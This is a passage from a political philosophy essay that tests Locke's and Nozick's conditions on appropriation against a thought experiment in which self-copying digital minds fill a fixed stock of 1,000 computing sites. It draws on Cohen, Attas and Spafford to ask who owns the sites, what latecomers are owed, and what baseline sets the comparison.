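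The founder could instead claim the copy's work because it made the copy. The historian of political thought James Tully believes that Locke bases property on making, so that people have rights over what they make, much as God has rights over the people he made. Waldron objects that this would give human makers absolute rights. Sreenivasan replies that only creating something gives an absolute right, while making gives a weaker one. Dick explains in *Hunger, Need, and the Boundaries of Lockean Property* that making, in Locke's sense, only rearranges existing things. Copying a mind onto existing hardware would be making, so even on Tully's view the founder would get only a weaker right. The philosopher A. John Simmons rejects basing property on making at all, since Locke says that people own themselves even though they did not make themselves. This seems the better argument, and it applies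 to copies too.

The remaining candidate for owner is the lineage as a group. Locke's text gives this some support, since he often writes about what a man and his family may take. But his examples suggest that members of a growing family become separate owners. Abraham and Lot, who were uncle and nephew, divided their pasture when their herds grew too large to share it, and Esau left his father and brother and settled on Mount Seir. On that basis, each copy owns the one site it works.

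### What charity would give a latecomer

Locke places another limit on owners, though it appears outside chapter V. Waldron (2005), in *Nozick and Locke*, argues that rights to well-being come first in Locke's theory and that property rights must fit around them. The main evidence is section 42 of the *First Treatise*, where Locke says that a needy person with no other means to subsist has a right to enough of another's surplus goods to keep him from extreme want. He adds that an owner may no more use someone's need to make him a vassal than a stronger man may hold a dagger to a weaker one's throat and offer him death or slavery.

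Scholars disagree about how strong this right is. Dick thinks nobody has a right to keep surplus property while someone else needs it to survive. Udi (2015), in *Locke and the Fundamental Right to Preservation*, argues that governments may enforce the duty, and cites Locke's 1697 proposal to reform poor relief. Lamb and Thompson, in *The Meaning of Charity in Locke’s Political Thought*, think that Locke saw charity mainly as a disposition and that the evidence for an enforceable right is weak. In a 1667 essay, for example, Locke calls giving to beggars a duty but sees nothing wrong with a law that forbids it. Section 42 favours Dick and Udi, since Locke says there that owners cannot justly deny the needy what they require.

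Even an enforceable right would give the latecomers little, because they can claim only surplus, and a copy that owns one site and needs it to run has none. Locke puts each person's own survival first, so Dick accepts that people may keep what they need to stay alive even if others die as a result. If each of the 991 copies owns its own site, none of them has to give it up. If the founding mind owned all the sites and left 100 empty, the latecomers would have a strong claim to those, but it could avoid this by putting a copy on each site before they arrived. Charity therefore requires less of the lineage as it fills more of the available space.

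This looks like a loophole. Someone who invited friends to finish his spare bread because he saw a beggar coming would not have done his duty. But once the copies exist, each has needs of its own, and shutting one down because of what its maker did would be harsh.

Sharing time on the sites may be a better answer. A copy that can pause safely does not need its site all the time, so some of that time may count as surplus. If all 1,100 minds took turns on the 1,000 sites, each could run for about 91% of the time. But the latecomers could not demand an equal share as charity, because charity covers only extreme want. A latecomer that could survive on one hour a day would be entitled to only that hour. One that could be stored indefinitely without harm might not be in extreme want at all.

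The latecomers would not own anything either. Udi points out that the duty of charity limits how people may use their property, not what they may acquire, so a copy that shared its site would still own it. Charity is also only for those with no other means to subsist, so a latecomer that could earn running time by working for a copy might not qualify.

In an essay of 1695 that Udi also discusses, Locke says that a merchant may charge high prices in a famine, but is guilty of murder if he charges so much that his customers starve to death. Presumably a copy that rented out its site would face a similar limit on the rent. Below that limit, it could set any terms it liked. Layman objects to this kind of dependence, arguing that a worker who must choose between his employer's terms and just enough support to stay alive is not free.

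Widerquist thinks Locke probably accepted the reply that workers are free enough if employers compete for them. This reply is less convincing when nearly all the owners are copies of one mind. If they reason alike, a latecomer turned away by one can expect the same answer from the other 990.

The 100 latecomers might have a better claim on the nine founders that created them. Lamb and Thompson note that Locke gives children a claim on their parents for the comforts of life as well as bare subsistence, because children are born unable to provide for themselves. The latecomers are in much the same position, but their founders have no sites to spare.

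## Nozick's weaker condition

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974, pp. 174–182), Nozick starts from Locke's idea that claiming a resource should leave others no worse off. He asks what "worse off" must mean if anyone is to own anything in a crowded world, and discusses water holes, islands and medicines.

### Losing the use and losing the chance to own

Appropriating a thing takes away other people's liberty to use it, but this need not harm them. If Nozick appropriates a grain of sand from the beach at Coney Island, nobody else may do as they like with that grain, but plenty of other grains are left for them. He might also use the grain in a way that benefits them enough to make up for the loss.

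Nozick distinguishes two ways an appropriation can harm others. Suppose a herder fences the last unowned meadow in a valley. Neighbours who hoped to fence it themselves lose the chance to improve their position by owning it, and those who grazed their goats there lose the use of it. A stringent proviso would forbid both losses unless something made up for them. Nozick adopts a weaker proviso that forbids only the loss of use.

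Nozick gives surprisingly little argument for choosing the weaker condition. He says it is arguable that nobody can legitimately complain if the weaker proviso is satisfied, and admits that this is less clear than it would be under the stringent condition. One reason for his choice is surely that the stringent condition threatens to rule out permanent property altogether. His remarks about competition suggest another. If I appropriate materials, make the same goods as you and win some of your customers, you are worse off, but the proviso does not cover that kind of loss. Similarly, the other nine founders would have no complaint under the proviso if the lineage rented out computing time and drove down the price they could charge. Someone who misses out on an unowned thing because another person got there first has arguably suffered much the same kind of loss, since she has lost a prospect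 rather than something she already enjoyed.

For minds that copy themselves, however, the two losses are hard to separate. A site runs only one mind at a time, so using it means occupying it, whereas many herders can use an unowned meadow in the same week. A founder that wants a copy needs somewhere to run it, and may not care whether it owns the site or just uses it. Once all 1,000 sites have owners, the founder has lost the chance either to own or to use another one. The weaker proviso may therefore be less lenient here than in the cases Nozick had in mind, where people who come too late to own anything can often still use something.

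### From the last claim back to the first

People often say that Locke's condition once held but no longer does. Nozick sets out an argument that if it fails now, it can never have allowed permanent property:

1. Z is the first person who finds too little left to appropriate. Y, who made the last claim, took away Z's chance, so Y's claim breaks the condition.
2. If Y was not permitted to make that claim, then X, who came just before, made the last permissible one. X left Y nothing that Y could rightfully take, so X's claim breaks the condition too.
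3. The same reasoning applies to W, who came before X, and so on back to A, who made the first claim of all.

In the 1,000-site example, Z could be one of the other nine founders, if it decides in month 10 that it wants a copy after all. The copy on the thousandth site has left Z nothing to claim, so that copy's claim fails. By the same reasoning, the claim to the 999th site fails, and so does each earlier claim, back to those of the ten founders, who took their sites when 990 others were free. Under the stringent condition, nobody owns anything, not even the founders that never copied themselves.

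The speed of copying makes no difference to this argument. A lineage that doubled once a century would take a thousand years to fill the sites, but its claims would fail in the same way. The argument requires only a limited stock and someone who eventually wants more of it. In *The Institution of Property*, Schmidtz quotes Judith Thomson and several other philosophers who think for similar reasons that it is impossible, or almost impossible, to leave enough and as good when things are scarce. Thomson points out that the world contains a finite number of things, so every taking leaves less for others. Schmidtz disagrees because he thinks people who appropriate land usually create more wealth for others than they remove.

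Nozick suggests that Locke may have meant the spoilage limit to postpone the point at which the argument begins, but the limit would not delay a lineage that leaves no site unused.

Under the weaker proviso, the argument rules out only the last claim. Assume for now that the proviso protects the latecomers and that they could have run on any site without an owner. The copy that claims the thousandth site leaves them nothing to use, so its claim violates the proviso. But the copy that claimed the 999th site left one they could still use. They lost only the chance to own a site, which the weaker proviso does not forbid, so that claim stands, as do all the earlier ones.

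A single shared site would be of little use to 100 latecomers, since each could run for only about 14 minutes a day. Nozick recognises that as less remains in common, crowding and inconvenience may worsen the position of those who use what is left, unless appropriation stops far short of that point. If each latecomer would otherwise have had its own site, appropriation has to stop at 900 sites.

The lineage passes that number in month 10. There are 521 owners at the end of month 9, so the first 379 of the 479 claims in month 10 satisfy the condition and the last 100 break it. All the claims up to month 9 stand, and the ten founders keep their sites. This result is much more believable than the stringent condition's, but if the copies all claim their sites at the same time, nothing distinguishes the 100 bad claims from the 379 good ones.

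### What compensation has to cover

An appropriator whose claim would otherwise break the proviso can still become an owner by compensating the people the claim would harm. The compensation only has to keep them from ending up worse off, so it need not include a share of the appropriator's gains. Nozick illustrates this in a note on the French socialist Charles Fourier, who thought society owed people a guaranteed minimum because civilisation had taken away their liberty to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick thinks this goes too far, and that compensation would be due only to people, if any, for whom civilisation was a net loss.

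By the same reasoning, a founder that never wanted copies gets nothing, as long as it runs as well in month 10 as it did in month 0. The latecomers have a stronger claim, because they cannot run at all. But they can claim only the running time they would otherwise have had, no matter how rich the lineage has become.

It is less clear what happens to owners who do not compensate others. According to the entry on Nozick in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who acquired their holdings justly owe compensation if the proviso is violated, but they do not have to surrender the holdings. Nozick's own wording is harsher. He writes that an appropriation that would violate the proviso is illegitimate unless the appropriator compensates the others. A copy that owns nothing except the site it runs on can compensate others only with running time, so on the harsher view it may have to pause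 for part of each day to keep its title.

### Does a sound title shrink?

Nozick holds that every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso, so an owner may not transfer property into a combined holding that violates the proviso, or use property in a way that does. If the proviso applied only to the initial claim, someone forbidden to appropriate all the drinkable water in the world could evade it by appropriating some and buying the rest.

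Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, explains how a limit of this kind can survive a voluntary sale. If the public has a right of way across my land, anyone who buys the land must still let people cross it. He also imagines a rule under which people may hold no more than 150% of the average share of wealth, and any excess belongs to the king. If a million basketball fans each freely gave a star player 25 cents, he would still have to hand over any excess, because the fans could give him only the conditional rights they had.

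In Nozick's main example, a man owns a water hole in a desert and all the others dry up. Although this is not his fault, he may no longer charge whatever he likes for his water. Similarly, someone who owns the only island in an area may not order a castaway to leave as a trespasser. Nozick thinks the owner's rights never extended that far in these cases, so the emergency does not override them.

A copy that claims a site in month 3 leaves 983 sites free, so its title is sound. Once the last free site is claimed in month 10, the copy is in a position like that of the man with the water hole. It still owns its site and did nothing wrong in claiming it, but it can no longer exclude others on any terms it likes. That limit was always part of its title, but it only now has an effect.

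Nobody has reason to invoke that limit until someone needs a site. In month 10, all nine of the other founders have one. In month 12 the latecomers arrive, much like castaways, except that the founders chose to create them with no site to run on. If a captain deliberately put a hundred passengers ashore on someone else's island, the owner would have a grievance against the captain, but that would not entitle him to drive the passengers into the sea.

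The copy from month 3 is also less innocent than the man with the water hole, because it helped cause the shortage, while he had nothing to do with the drought. The lineage has eight members in month 3, and they all keep copying. By month 10, each of the eight and its descendants together account for about 124 sites.

Nozick notes that the case would be different if the owner had taken special precautions to stop his water hole from drying up. A copy could appeal to this exception if it saved its site from a disaster that destroyed all the others, but not if its relatives had filled the other sites. The exception might also cover a lineage that built new sites from materials anyone could get.

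Unlike the island's owner, who can make room for the castaway without leaving, a copy has to pause before a latecomer can run on its site. The copy might therefore argue that its presence, rather than its title, keeps the latecomer out. Even if nobody owned the site, the copy would be running there, and others could not stop it without attacking the copy itself.

This argument would protect the copy only while it was running. The copy could not pause for a year and keep the site empty, or demand a very high rent for time it did not need. The argument also succeeds only if we imagine the copies still running on the sites when we ask how well off the latecomers would have been without property.

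### When no single owner takes much

Nozick says that an owner may not use a holding in a way that violates the proviso, whether "in coordination with others or independently of them". He seems to anticipate an objection that a copy might naturally make, that it is nothing like a man who owns all the water in a desert because it holds only a thousandth of the sites.

This phrase can be understood in two ways. It might mean only that an owner may not violate the proviso alone or as part of a group that acts together. In that case, if 991 copies had no agreement with one another and did no harm individually, none of them would violate it. Or it might mean that separate owners can violate the proviso jointly without intending to, because the effects of their holdings add up.

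The broader interpretation fits better with the rest of Nozick's discussion. Nozick says that when someone appropriates part of the water supply and later acquires the rest, the original appropriation may have been permissible, and the violation comes from the combination of that act and everything that followed. The man with the last water hole also shows that an owner can come under the proviso without doing anything wrong. The narrower interpretation has a strange consequence if ten people own ten water holes in a desert and each separately turns away a traveller who is dying of thirst. The traveller would have no complaint against any of them, because each could say that there were nine other places to ask.

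*The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* describes how joint violations could work. In its example, Smith's property and Jones's property together leave Adams worse off than in a world without appropriation, though neither would do so alone. A payment of £10,000 would compensate Adams. The fairest split would be £5,000 each from Smith and Jones, but Adams has no reason to care who pays. Both holdings are just if Smith or a stranger pays the full amount, and both are unjust if nobody pays.

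The article applies this reasoning to Kiribati, a Pacific state of low-lying islands that rising seas threaten to cover. Nobody can tell whose car or factory is responsible, but according to the article, this isn't needed to establish an injustice. Every holding that contributed to the islanders' situation is unjust unless someone makes sure that the islanders fare at least as well as they would have without appropriation.

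In the 1,000-site example, the 100 latecomers would need a combined 2,400 hours of running time a day to run without interruption. If all 1,000 owners contributed equally, each would have to pause for 2 hours and 24 minutes a day. 100 owners could instead volunteer to pause indefinitely, and the other 900 could keep their sites with a clear title. If nobody gave up any time, all the titles would be defective.

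This applies to the other nine founders' titles as well as the lineage's. A latecomer could run equally well on a founder's site or a copy's, so each site contributes equally to the shortage. If compensation is divided equally among the sites, the lineage owes 99.1% of it because it holds 99.1% of the sites, regardless of how it got them. Showing that the lineage did something worse than the nine founders would take a further argument, perhaps that it should answer for its copying as a group.

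Some copies could also correctly say that their own claims made no difference. If one of the 479 copies that found a site in month 10 had held back, one of the 33 that failed would have taken its place. Up to 33 could have held back and every site would still have been taken. We have to look at the combined effect of the claims, because judging each one by itself would excuse all 479 copies, even though together they took everything that was left.

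This is somewhat at odds with Nozick's usual approach, in which the justice of a holding depends on how its owner acquired it. It also puts much ordinary property in doubt. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* accepts this result and argues that the proviso may be radically demanding if it also protects animals whose homes climate change destroys. Nozick expected the proviso to have very little effect and would presumably have resisted this result. But the alternative is to let any number of people jointly deprive someone of the means to live, as long as each takes only a little, which seems worse.

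If the broader interpretation is right, the copies can violate the proviso without coordinating, though coordination makes a violation more likely. Owners who act separately have reason to undercut one another, so a latecomer refused by one may find another who wants the rent. If all 991 copies agreed to refuse, the effect would be much the same as if a single owner had bought their sites, which the shadow of the proviso forbids. Copies that reason alike might all refuse without any agreement. It would then be hard to say whether they were acting together, but that would not affect whether they had violated the proviso.

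### How long a head start counts

Nozick mentions a case from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall that closely resembles fast copying. Travellers are heading for the only water in a desert, and one who is several miles ahead of the others gets there first and appropriates it all. Nozick thinks a theory with the proviso handles such cases correctly, because the others would soon have had the water themselves.

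Nozick takes a different view of someone who finds a new substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it treats a disease and appropriates the total supply. Other people are no worse off, because they would not have found the substance without him. But as time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it. Nozick thinks this might justify limiting the finder's title, for example his right to bequeath the substance. For similar reasons, Nozick suggests patents should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention independently.

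Suppose a lineage reaches a remote group of sites in year 5, and other minds would have arrived in year 20. For fifteen years, its claims deprive nobody of anything. From year 20, the others would have been using the sites, so the lineage must either make room for them or compensate them. The lineage's title is therefore unrestricted only during its fifteen-year head start, whereas Rashdall's traveller has a head start of only an hour or two.

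If nobody knows when the others would have come, the lineage's obligations could grow gradually. Suppose they would have had a 10% chance of arriving in each year after the lineage did. The probability of their coming within t years is then 1 − 0.9^t, which passes one half in the seventh year and reaches 88% after twenty. The lineage might owe them that fraction of the value they would have gotten from using the sites. A simpler rule would end its unrestricted title after seven years. Nozick does not go into such detail, but he describes the time limit on patents as a rough rule of thumb.

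Nozick's condition severely limits ownership in a race between copiers. If whoever reaches a site first owns it permanently, a founder that starts copying three months late ends up with 110 sites, while the first lineage gets 882. Without the first lineage, the second would have reached each stage of its expansion three months later than the first did. On Nozick's reasoning, the three-month lead therefore justifies about three months of exclusive use, not permanent ownership of 882 sites.

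Digital minds need not die, so a limit on bequests might never apply to them, and a fixed number of years would be better. Patents are little help in deciding what should happen when the term ends. Nozick says that independent inventors should be free to use their own inventions, since this takes nothing from the first inventor. But two minds cannot run on one site at the same time, so they would have to take turns or agree on a payment.

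The lineage could object that its arrival changed when the others would have come. If the others know the sites are full, they may never set out. When year 20 passes and nobody has appeared, the lineage can claim that it has deprived nobody of anything.

In his discussion of patents, Nozick notes that people who know of an invention will not usually try to reinvent it, so the lack of reinvention is little evidence that nobody else would have discovered it. He asks how long independent discovery would have taken if they had not known of the invention. Similarly, we should ask when others would have reached the resource if the lineage had not been there. Otherwise, an owner could extend its title indefinitely by leaving everyone else no reason to make the journey.

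This answer can also help the lineage. If the lineage shares its maps and sells its engines to the others, they might arrive in year 12 instead of year 20. They would have no complaint about the years between 12 and 20, because without the lineage they would not have been there yet.

Races make the question harder, because competitors may be hurrying only to keep up with one another, as in Hanson's model of space colonisation. If the lineage had not existed, the others might have waited until year 40, and the lineage could then claim a title of thirty-five years instead of fifteen. The longer title is justified only if the lineage was the only reason the others hurried. If there were several fast copiers, the rest would have raced one another without it and the runner-up would have arrived soon afterwards, so the winner of a close race gets only a short title.

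Any such date would be an estimate, though estimating is easier for a journey to a known place than for a discovery. Suppose two lineages set out together for a star ten light-years away, one at a fifth of the speed of light and the other at a tenth. The faster arrives after 50 years and the slower after 100, so the faster lineage's head start is 50 years.

The time limit does not help the lineage against the 100 latecomers in the 1,000-site example, because everyone could reach those sites from the beginning. If the sites had still been free in month 12, the latecomers could have used them immediately.

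### Markets and catastrophes

Nozick believes that a free market will not violate the proviso in practice. One of his reasons is that as someone buys more of a scarce substance, the price of the rest goes up, so it becomes harder to acquire it all. He can imagine exceptions, such as a buyer who secretly bids for every owner's supply at the same time, but he expects them almost never to occur.

This reason does not apply to the lineage, because it claims unowned sites instead of buying them. Claiming a site takes only effort, and the thousandth takes no more than the eleventh. Prices could restrain the lineage only once it had to buy from other owners, and by then it would already have 991 sites.

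Nozick's other reason is that people need very little to be no worse off. He seems to compare their actual position with the one they would have in a world without private property, though Vallentyne thinks each claim should have to pass the test separately. Nozick thinks private property makes a society so productive that hardly anyone falls below that level. Some of the benefits he lists depend on having many owners. People with new ideas do not have to convince any one person or small group to let them try, and unpopular people can look for work elsewhere. Both benefits would be much less secure if copies of a single mind owned almost everything.

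Nozick concludes that the question of violating the proviso arises only in a catastrophe or a desert-island situation. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* observes that he chooses examples in which people's lives are at stake. He writes about someone who owns all the drinkable water in the world, not all the emeralds or the most beautiful beaches. The article suggests that only life-and-death cases leave people worse off than they would be in a world without appropriation.

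By this standard, a founder that has a site but would have liked more copies has not suffered a catastrophe and is more like someone who wanted an emerald. A latecomer that cannot run at all is like the traveller without water. Its need alone does not give it a claim, because Nozick denies that a right to life is a right to whatever one needs to live. It has a claim only if, without the owners' titles, it would have had somewhere to run. Owners satisfy the proviso if they offer it running time on terms that leave it no worse off than it would have been without those titles. If they all refuse or demand too much, its case falls under the exception.

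A latecomer in safe storage would be a less obvious case, since it might wait for years without noticing. But it would still lose time it could have spent running, and the proviso concerns whether people are worse off, not whether they suffer.

Nozick presents catastrophes as rare misfortunes, such as a drought or a shipwreck. He thinks people would find a possible violation of the proviso no more interesting than any other logical possibility if it weren't for the effects of past injustices by states. Fast copying would make shortage a predictable result of ordinary growth. Once no free sites are left, every new mind depends on existing owners for somewhere to run, and the proviso, which Nozick expected almost never to matter, applies to every title.

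## Worse off compared with what

In month 10 of the 1,000-site example, each of the nine other founders still has one site, as it did in month 0. Whether the lineage has made them worse off depends on what they would have had otherwise. In a world where nobody could own a site, they might still have had one each. If one of them had been the first to copy itself, it might have had 991. The situation we compare against is the baseline, and philosophers who accept the proviso disagree about what it should be.

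Attas (2003), in *The Negative Principle of Just Appropriation*, argues that every version of the proviso either is implausible as a way of taking other people's interests into account or fails to support the kind of property rights libertarians defend. Spafford (2023), in *When ‘Enough and as Good’ is Not Good Enough*, lists five questions that Attas thinks any version must answer: in what respect people must be no worse off, what must not harm them, which people count, what the baseline is, and how long the condition must hold. The choice of baseline alone can determine whether the lineage rightfully owns 991 sites or none.

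### If nobody owned anything

Nozick's baseline seems to be a world without private property. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* defends this interpretation against a stricter one, under which we imagine only that one particular thing had stayed unowned. One of its arguments uses a case from Joachim Wündisch. Two people run logging businesses, and a third, tired of high timber prices, claims a forest. The price falls, so both loggers would have been better off if nobody had claimed that forest, but it would be strange for Nozick to conclude that she owes them compensation. This case doesn't settle the question, because Nozick could refuse to count losses from competition under either interpretation. His long description of the benefits of private property as a whole is stronger evidence, because it would be irrelevant under the stricter interpretation.

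A world without property would still make progress, though much more slowly, according to *The demandingness of Nozick’s ‘Lockean’ proviso*. Minds in such a world could also copy themselves, and the copies would need sites to run on. By month 10 the lineage would occupy the same 991 sites without owning them, and a founder that wanted to make a copy would find them all full, as it does now.

The nine founders have lost, at most, the use of sites whose occupants have paused. If every copy paused for a tenth of the time, about 99 of the lineage's sites would be idle at any moment. If no one owned the sites, the nine could run copies there, though they would have to compete with the lineage for the same hours.

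This result is lenient because the comparison assumes the lineage has no titles but leaves its copies where they are. The nine could fairly object that those copies fill the sites.

Other critics object that a world without property is only one of many alternatives. *Initial Acquisition* (2005), a blog post on Nozick's theory, quotes the political philosopher Will Kymlicka, who finds it odd to say that a system of property has not made a starving person worse off when she would have survived under a different one.

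### If someone else had come first

Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, imagines a world with only two people, A and B, who both live off unowned land. A can get m bushels of wheat from it and B can get n. A then appropriates so much of the land that B can no longer live off the rest, and offers B a wage of n + p bushels to work there. A is a good organiser, so output rises, and A ends up with m + q bushels, where q is greater than p. Since p is at least zero, B has no less wheat than before. A therefore satisfies Nozick's condition, if we ignore how B feels about taking orders.

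But B might have appropriated the land instead. Cohen works out what each would then have had, depending on how well B organises work.

| Who appropriates the land | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | m | n |
| A | m + q | n + p |
| B, who is as good an organiser as A | m + p | n + q |
| B, who is a better organiser than A | m + q + r | n + p + s |
| B, who cannot organise work at all | m | n |

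If m and n are both 10, p is 1 and q is 5, A's appropriation gives A 15 bushels and B 11. If B is an equally good organiser, B would have had the 15 by acting first. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served", especially if B held back out of regard for A.

If B is the better organiser, both would have done better with B as the owner (r and s are both greater than zero). Nozick's condition still lets A keep B out, because it compares A's ownership only with no ownership. In another variant, A has no talent for organising, so A pays B the same n + p bushels to design the division of labour, and B accepts because the alternative is starvation. Nozick's condition allows this too, even though B is responsible for the whole gain.

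The nine founders resemble B in the case where B is as capable as A. Any of them could have copied itself as fast as the first founder did, and would now hold the 991 sites if it alone had done so. A founder that held back because it saw that the sites would run out has an especially good complaint, since a first-come, first-served rule rewards the first founder's lineage for lacking that scruple. The complaint is weaker if the founder simply did not want copies at the time.

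However, the nine cannot all have what they would have had by going first, because that would take 8,919 sites and there are only 1,000. It would be more reasonable to imagine all ten founders copying from the start and ending up with 100 sites each. An equal division, which Cohen mentions as one of the alternatives we should consider, would give them the same number. By that standard, each of the nine is 99 sites short, and the lineage has 891 more than it should.

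Attas describes and answers a libertarian reply to Cohen. Suppose A's appropriation leaves a third person, C, better off than if the land had stayed unowned, but C would have done better still if B had taken it. According to the reply, A has not harmed C. At worst, A has failed to provide a further benefit, and libertarians think people have a duty not to harm others but no duty to benefit them. Attas answers that A, by taking the land, prevented B from taking it. We can test whether A has done something to C or merely failed to help by asking what would have happened if A had never existed. If B would then have taken the land and made C better off, A's action has left C worse off than C would otherwise have been.

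By this test, the lineage has left the nine founders much worse off, because all 991 sites would be free if its founder had never existed. But the nine had nine months in which they could see the lineage growing and could have copied themselves, while B in Cohen's story may have had no warning. A libertarian can say that they gave up their chance. This is a fair answer to a founder that could not decide what it wanted, but not to one that wanted a few copies eventually and would have had to race to make them.

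### If everyone had owned the sites together

Cohen thinks A's appropriation is justified only if nobody owned the land to begin with, even when it may look harmless because B can't organise work and so has nothing to gain by being the owner. If people owned the land jointly, as Locke's villagers owned their common, none of them could take a piece of it without the others' consent. If you and I jointly own a house, I can't section off a third of it for myself against your will, even if what I leave you is worth more than your share of the whole was.

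A joint owner's right to refuse is valuable even when she would benefit from saying yes. B can withhold consent until A offers a larger share of the extra wheat. According to Cohen, Nozick needs the premise that the world starts out unowned rather than jointly owned, but Nozick neither states nor defends it.

If the ten founders had owned the 1,000 sites jointly in month 0, they might have agreed that whenever the lineage took a site, each other founder would get one too. The 990 free sites would then have run out after 99 copies, leaving each founder with 100 sites. Founders with no interest in copying might have settled for much less.

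The voting rule would matter a lot. If a majority decided and every copy had a vote, the lineage would outvote the other nine founders from month 4, when it would have 16 members. Requiring unanimous consent would let each founder protect itself with a veto.

The usual libertarian objection is that joint ownership makes self-ownership worthless, because people would need everyone's permission to do anything. Cohen accepts this but adds that a worker without property is in a similar position, because he cannot use the means of production without a capitalist's permission. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* replies that under private property someone is left in this position only in the peculiar case where two people exist and one owns everything, whereas under joint ownership everybody is.

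This reply is convincing for human societies with many owners, but fast copying makes the peculiar case much less unusual. If the 991 copies act as one, a founder that needs a second site can ask only the lineage or the eight other founders, and none of those eight has a site to spare.

Once we compare private property with joint ownership, it is hard to say which other alternatives to leave out. Cohen thinks we should also ask how people would have fared under various kinds of socialism. Even if we reasonably ignore some alternatives, such as a world in which everyone is the slave of the tallest person, somebody would almost always have done better under one that we cannot ignore. A strong proviso would therefore condemn every economic system, including socialism.

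Cohen concludes that we should give up testing whole economic systems in this way. He considers one possible replacement, the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which requires only that the worst-off people in a system do at least as well as the worst-off people, whoever they might be, would do in any other. A system can satisfy this principle, but the principle is no longer a version of the proviso, because it does not guarantee that any particular person will be no worse off.

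*Initial Acquisition* ends in a similar difficulty, describing Nozick's proviso as far too lax and a proviso that forbids every appropriation as too strict, but finding no clear position in between. For the 1,000-site example, the comparison in which all ten founders copy from the start may be a reasonable compromise. It treats the founders alike and gives a definite answer, though it would be much harder to apply if they had different abilities or plans.

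### Why a good system does not excuse every taking

Attas thinks that critics concede too much when they compare capitalism with other systems. The proviso is supposed to show that one person may take one thing, so he calls the benefits of a whole system "completely off the point". Spafford agrees with the conclusion but thinks it needs more argument, because we often justify an act by something larger that it is part of. For example, a surgeon may cut open a patient's chest because the operation as a whole will save her life.

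Spafford develops the argument in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, a chapter of his book on social anarchism. Suppose a nurse puts a small metal sphere in a patient's chest during an operation. The patient is still much better off than she would have been without surgery, but this doesn't justify the sphere. Or suppose a guest at a child's birthday party shoves cake in her face. If she is still glad to have had the party, the guest has left her no worse off than if there had been no party. He has still wronged her, because the right comparison is with the same party without the cake in her face.

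In his example about property, a farmer appropriates an unowned field to grow peanuts. Her neighbour used to enjoy the field and is allergic to peanuts. He eats food from many other farms, which makes him better off than he would be in a world without property, so Nozick's condition allows the farmer to keep the field. But the other farms would have fed him even if she had left the field unowned.

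A defender of Nozick might answer that appropriating a field is more like the surgeon's incision than the nurse's sphere. Spafford replies that the incision is justified because it helps to save the patient. Likewise, an appropriation can pass a test applied to it alone if it helps to make the neighbour better off. Otherwise it is like the sphere, and the benefits of the larger system do not excuse it.

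This argument seems right, and it applies to the lineage. Each of the nine founders may benefit from secure ownership, since it can pause without losing its site. But the nine could have had this benefit even if the lineage had stopped at ten sites, so it doesn't justify the lineage's other 981 claims. To defend those, the lineage would need to show that the additional claims themselves benefited the nine founders.

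### If the appropriator had never existed

Spafford's own baseline is the world in which the appropriator never existed. He chooses it to identify who is responsible for a loss. Suppose one person pours a bucket of sand into a house while another watches and does not help clean it up. The owner would have been better off if either had chosen differently. But if the onlooker had never existed, the sand would still be there, so only the person who poured it is responsible.

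Spafford rejects comparing people's situation with what it would have been if the appropriator had not acted. In Spafford's counterexample, someone carries a woman into a doorway against her will. A fire breaks out and she refuses to move, so another person cannot escape and is badly hurt. She would have been in the way even if she had not acted at all, but she still seems responsible. A copy is in a similar position when it first wakes up, because it is already running on a site that its maker chose.

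Spafford corrects the baseline by removing the appropriator but keeping the good and bad effects he has already had on others. Otherwise, someone who cleaned sand out of your house last week could pour a bucketful in today and say that you are no worse off than if he had never existed. The lineage therefore could not excuse its claims by pointing to favours it had done the nine founders beforehand.

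Hardly any appropriation passes this test. Spafford assumes for the comparison that everyone respects the new owner's rights, and he asks whether anyone ends up worse off. Appropriating a beach harms anyone who liked to walk there and doesn't benefit from what the owner builds. If someone appropriates a pond and prevents overfishing, most people may gain, because they can buy fish for years instead of eating free fish for a few weeks. But the appropriation still fails the test if even one person wanted fish only for those few weeks.

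Even an appropriation that benefits everyone can fail the proviso, because an owner may choose which of her rights to enforce. Suppose an explorer claims a waterfall, and a hiker arrives who wants to swim there every morning. The hiker doesn't know that her sunscreen would permanently make the only source of drinking water taste of soap. She is better off if she never swims, so the explorer's right to keep her out seems to benefit her. But the explorer could let her swim once and then keep her out. The hiker would then have soapy water without the daily swims she would have had if nobody owned the waterfall. Spafford requires that no such pattern of permissions could leave anyone worse off, and concludes that practically nobody has ever come to own a natural resource.

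In the 1,000-site example, the lineage would not exist without its founder, so we have to imagine all 991 of its sites free. Another founder that wants a copy in month 10 would then have had a site for it, so the lineage's titles fail the proviso.

The result is less clear-cut if we treat each copy as a separate appropriator. Suppose the copy made in month 1 had never existed, and its maker had not replaced it until month 2. The lineage would have had 512 members in month 10 instead of 991, and would have filled the remaining sites in month 11. This copy and its descendants have therefore deprived the nine founders of only one month of access. Any one of the last 479 copies seems to have made no difference to the founders, since another copy would have taken its place.

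Spafford argues that a claimant cannot excuse taking a resource by saying that someone else would have taken it anyway. The other person's claim would also have violated the proviso, so it would not have made them the owner. Copies therefore cannot defend their titles by saying that another copy would have claimed the resource. The argument does not help a founder that just wants somewhere to run a copy, because someone else could still have occupied the site without owning it.

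The lineage might do better to question whether it is responsible for the founders' loss. Spafford thinks that you are not responsible for my loss if I bring it on myself by choice and could have avoided it. The nine founders could have avoided theirs by copying sooner, but only by making copies before they wanted them, and no one should create a mind just to claim resources early.

Spafford's view also undermines the nine founders' own claims. If one of the nine had never existed, the lineage could have had one more site, so that founder has made the lineage worse off and does not own its site either. All 1,000 titles are therefore defective, and the nine have no special complaint about fast copying. Some other principle must then decide who may use what. Spafford turns to luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off than others except through their own choices. If each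 copy counts as a separate mind, the nine and the copies are already equal, with one site each, and the nine would no longer have any complaint.

Spafford's proviso also weakens people's rights over their own bodies. Someone who stands in the only doorway to your office makes you late for work, and you would have been on time if she had never existed. He concludes that you may push her aside, because you want to get through the doorway, not to gain anything from her body. You may not take her kidney, since you would not have had it if she had never existed.

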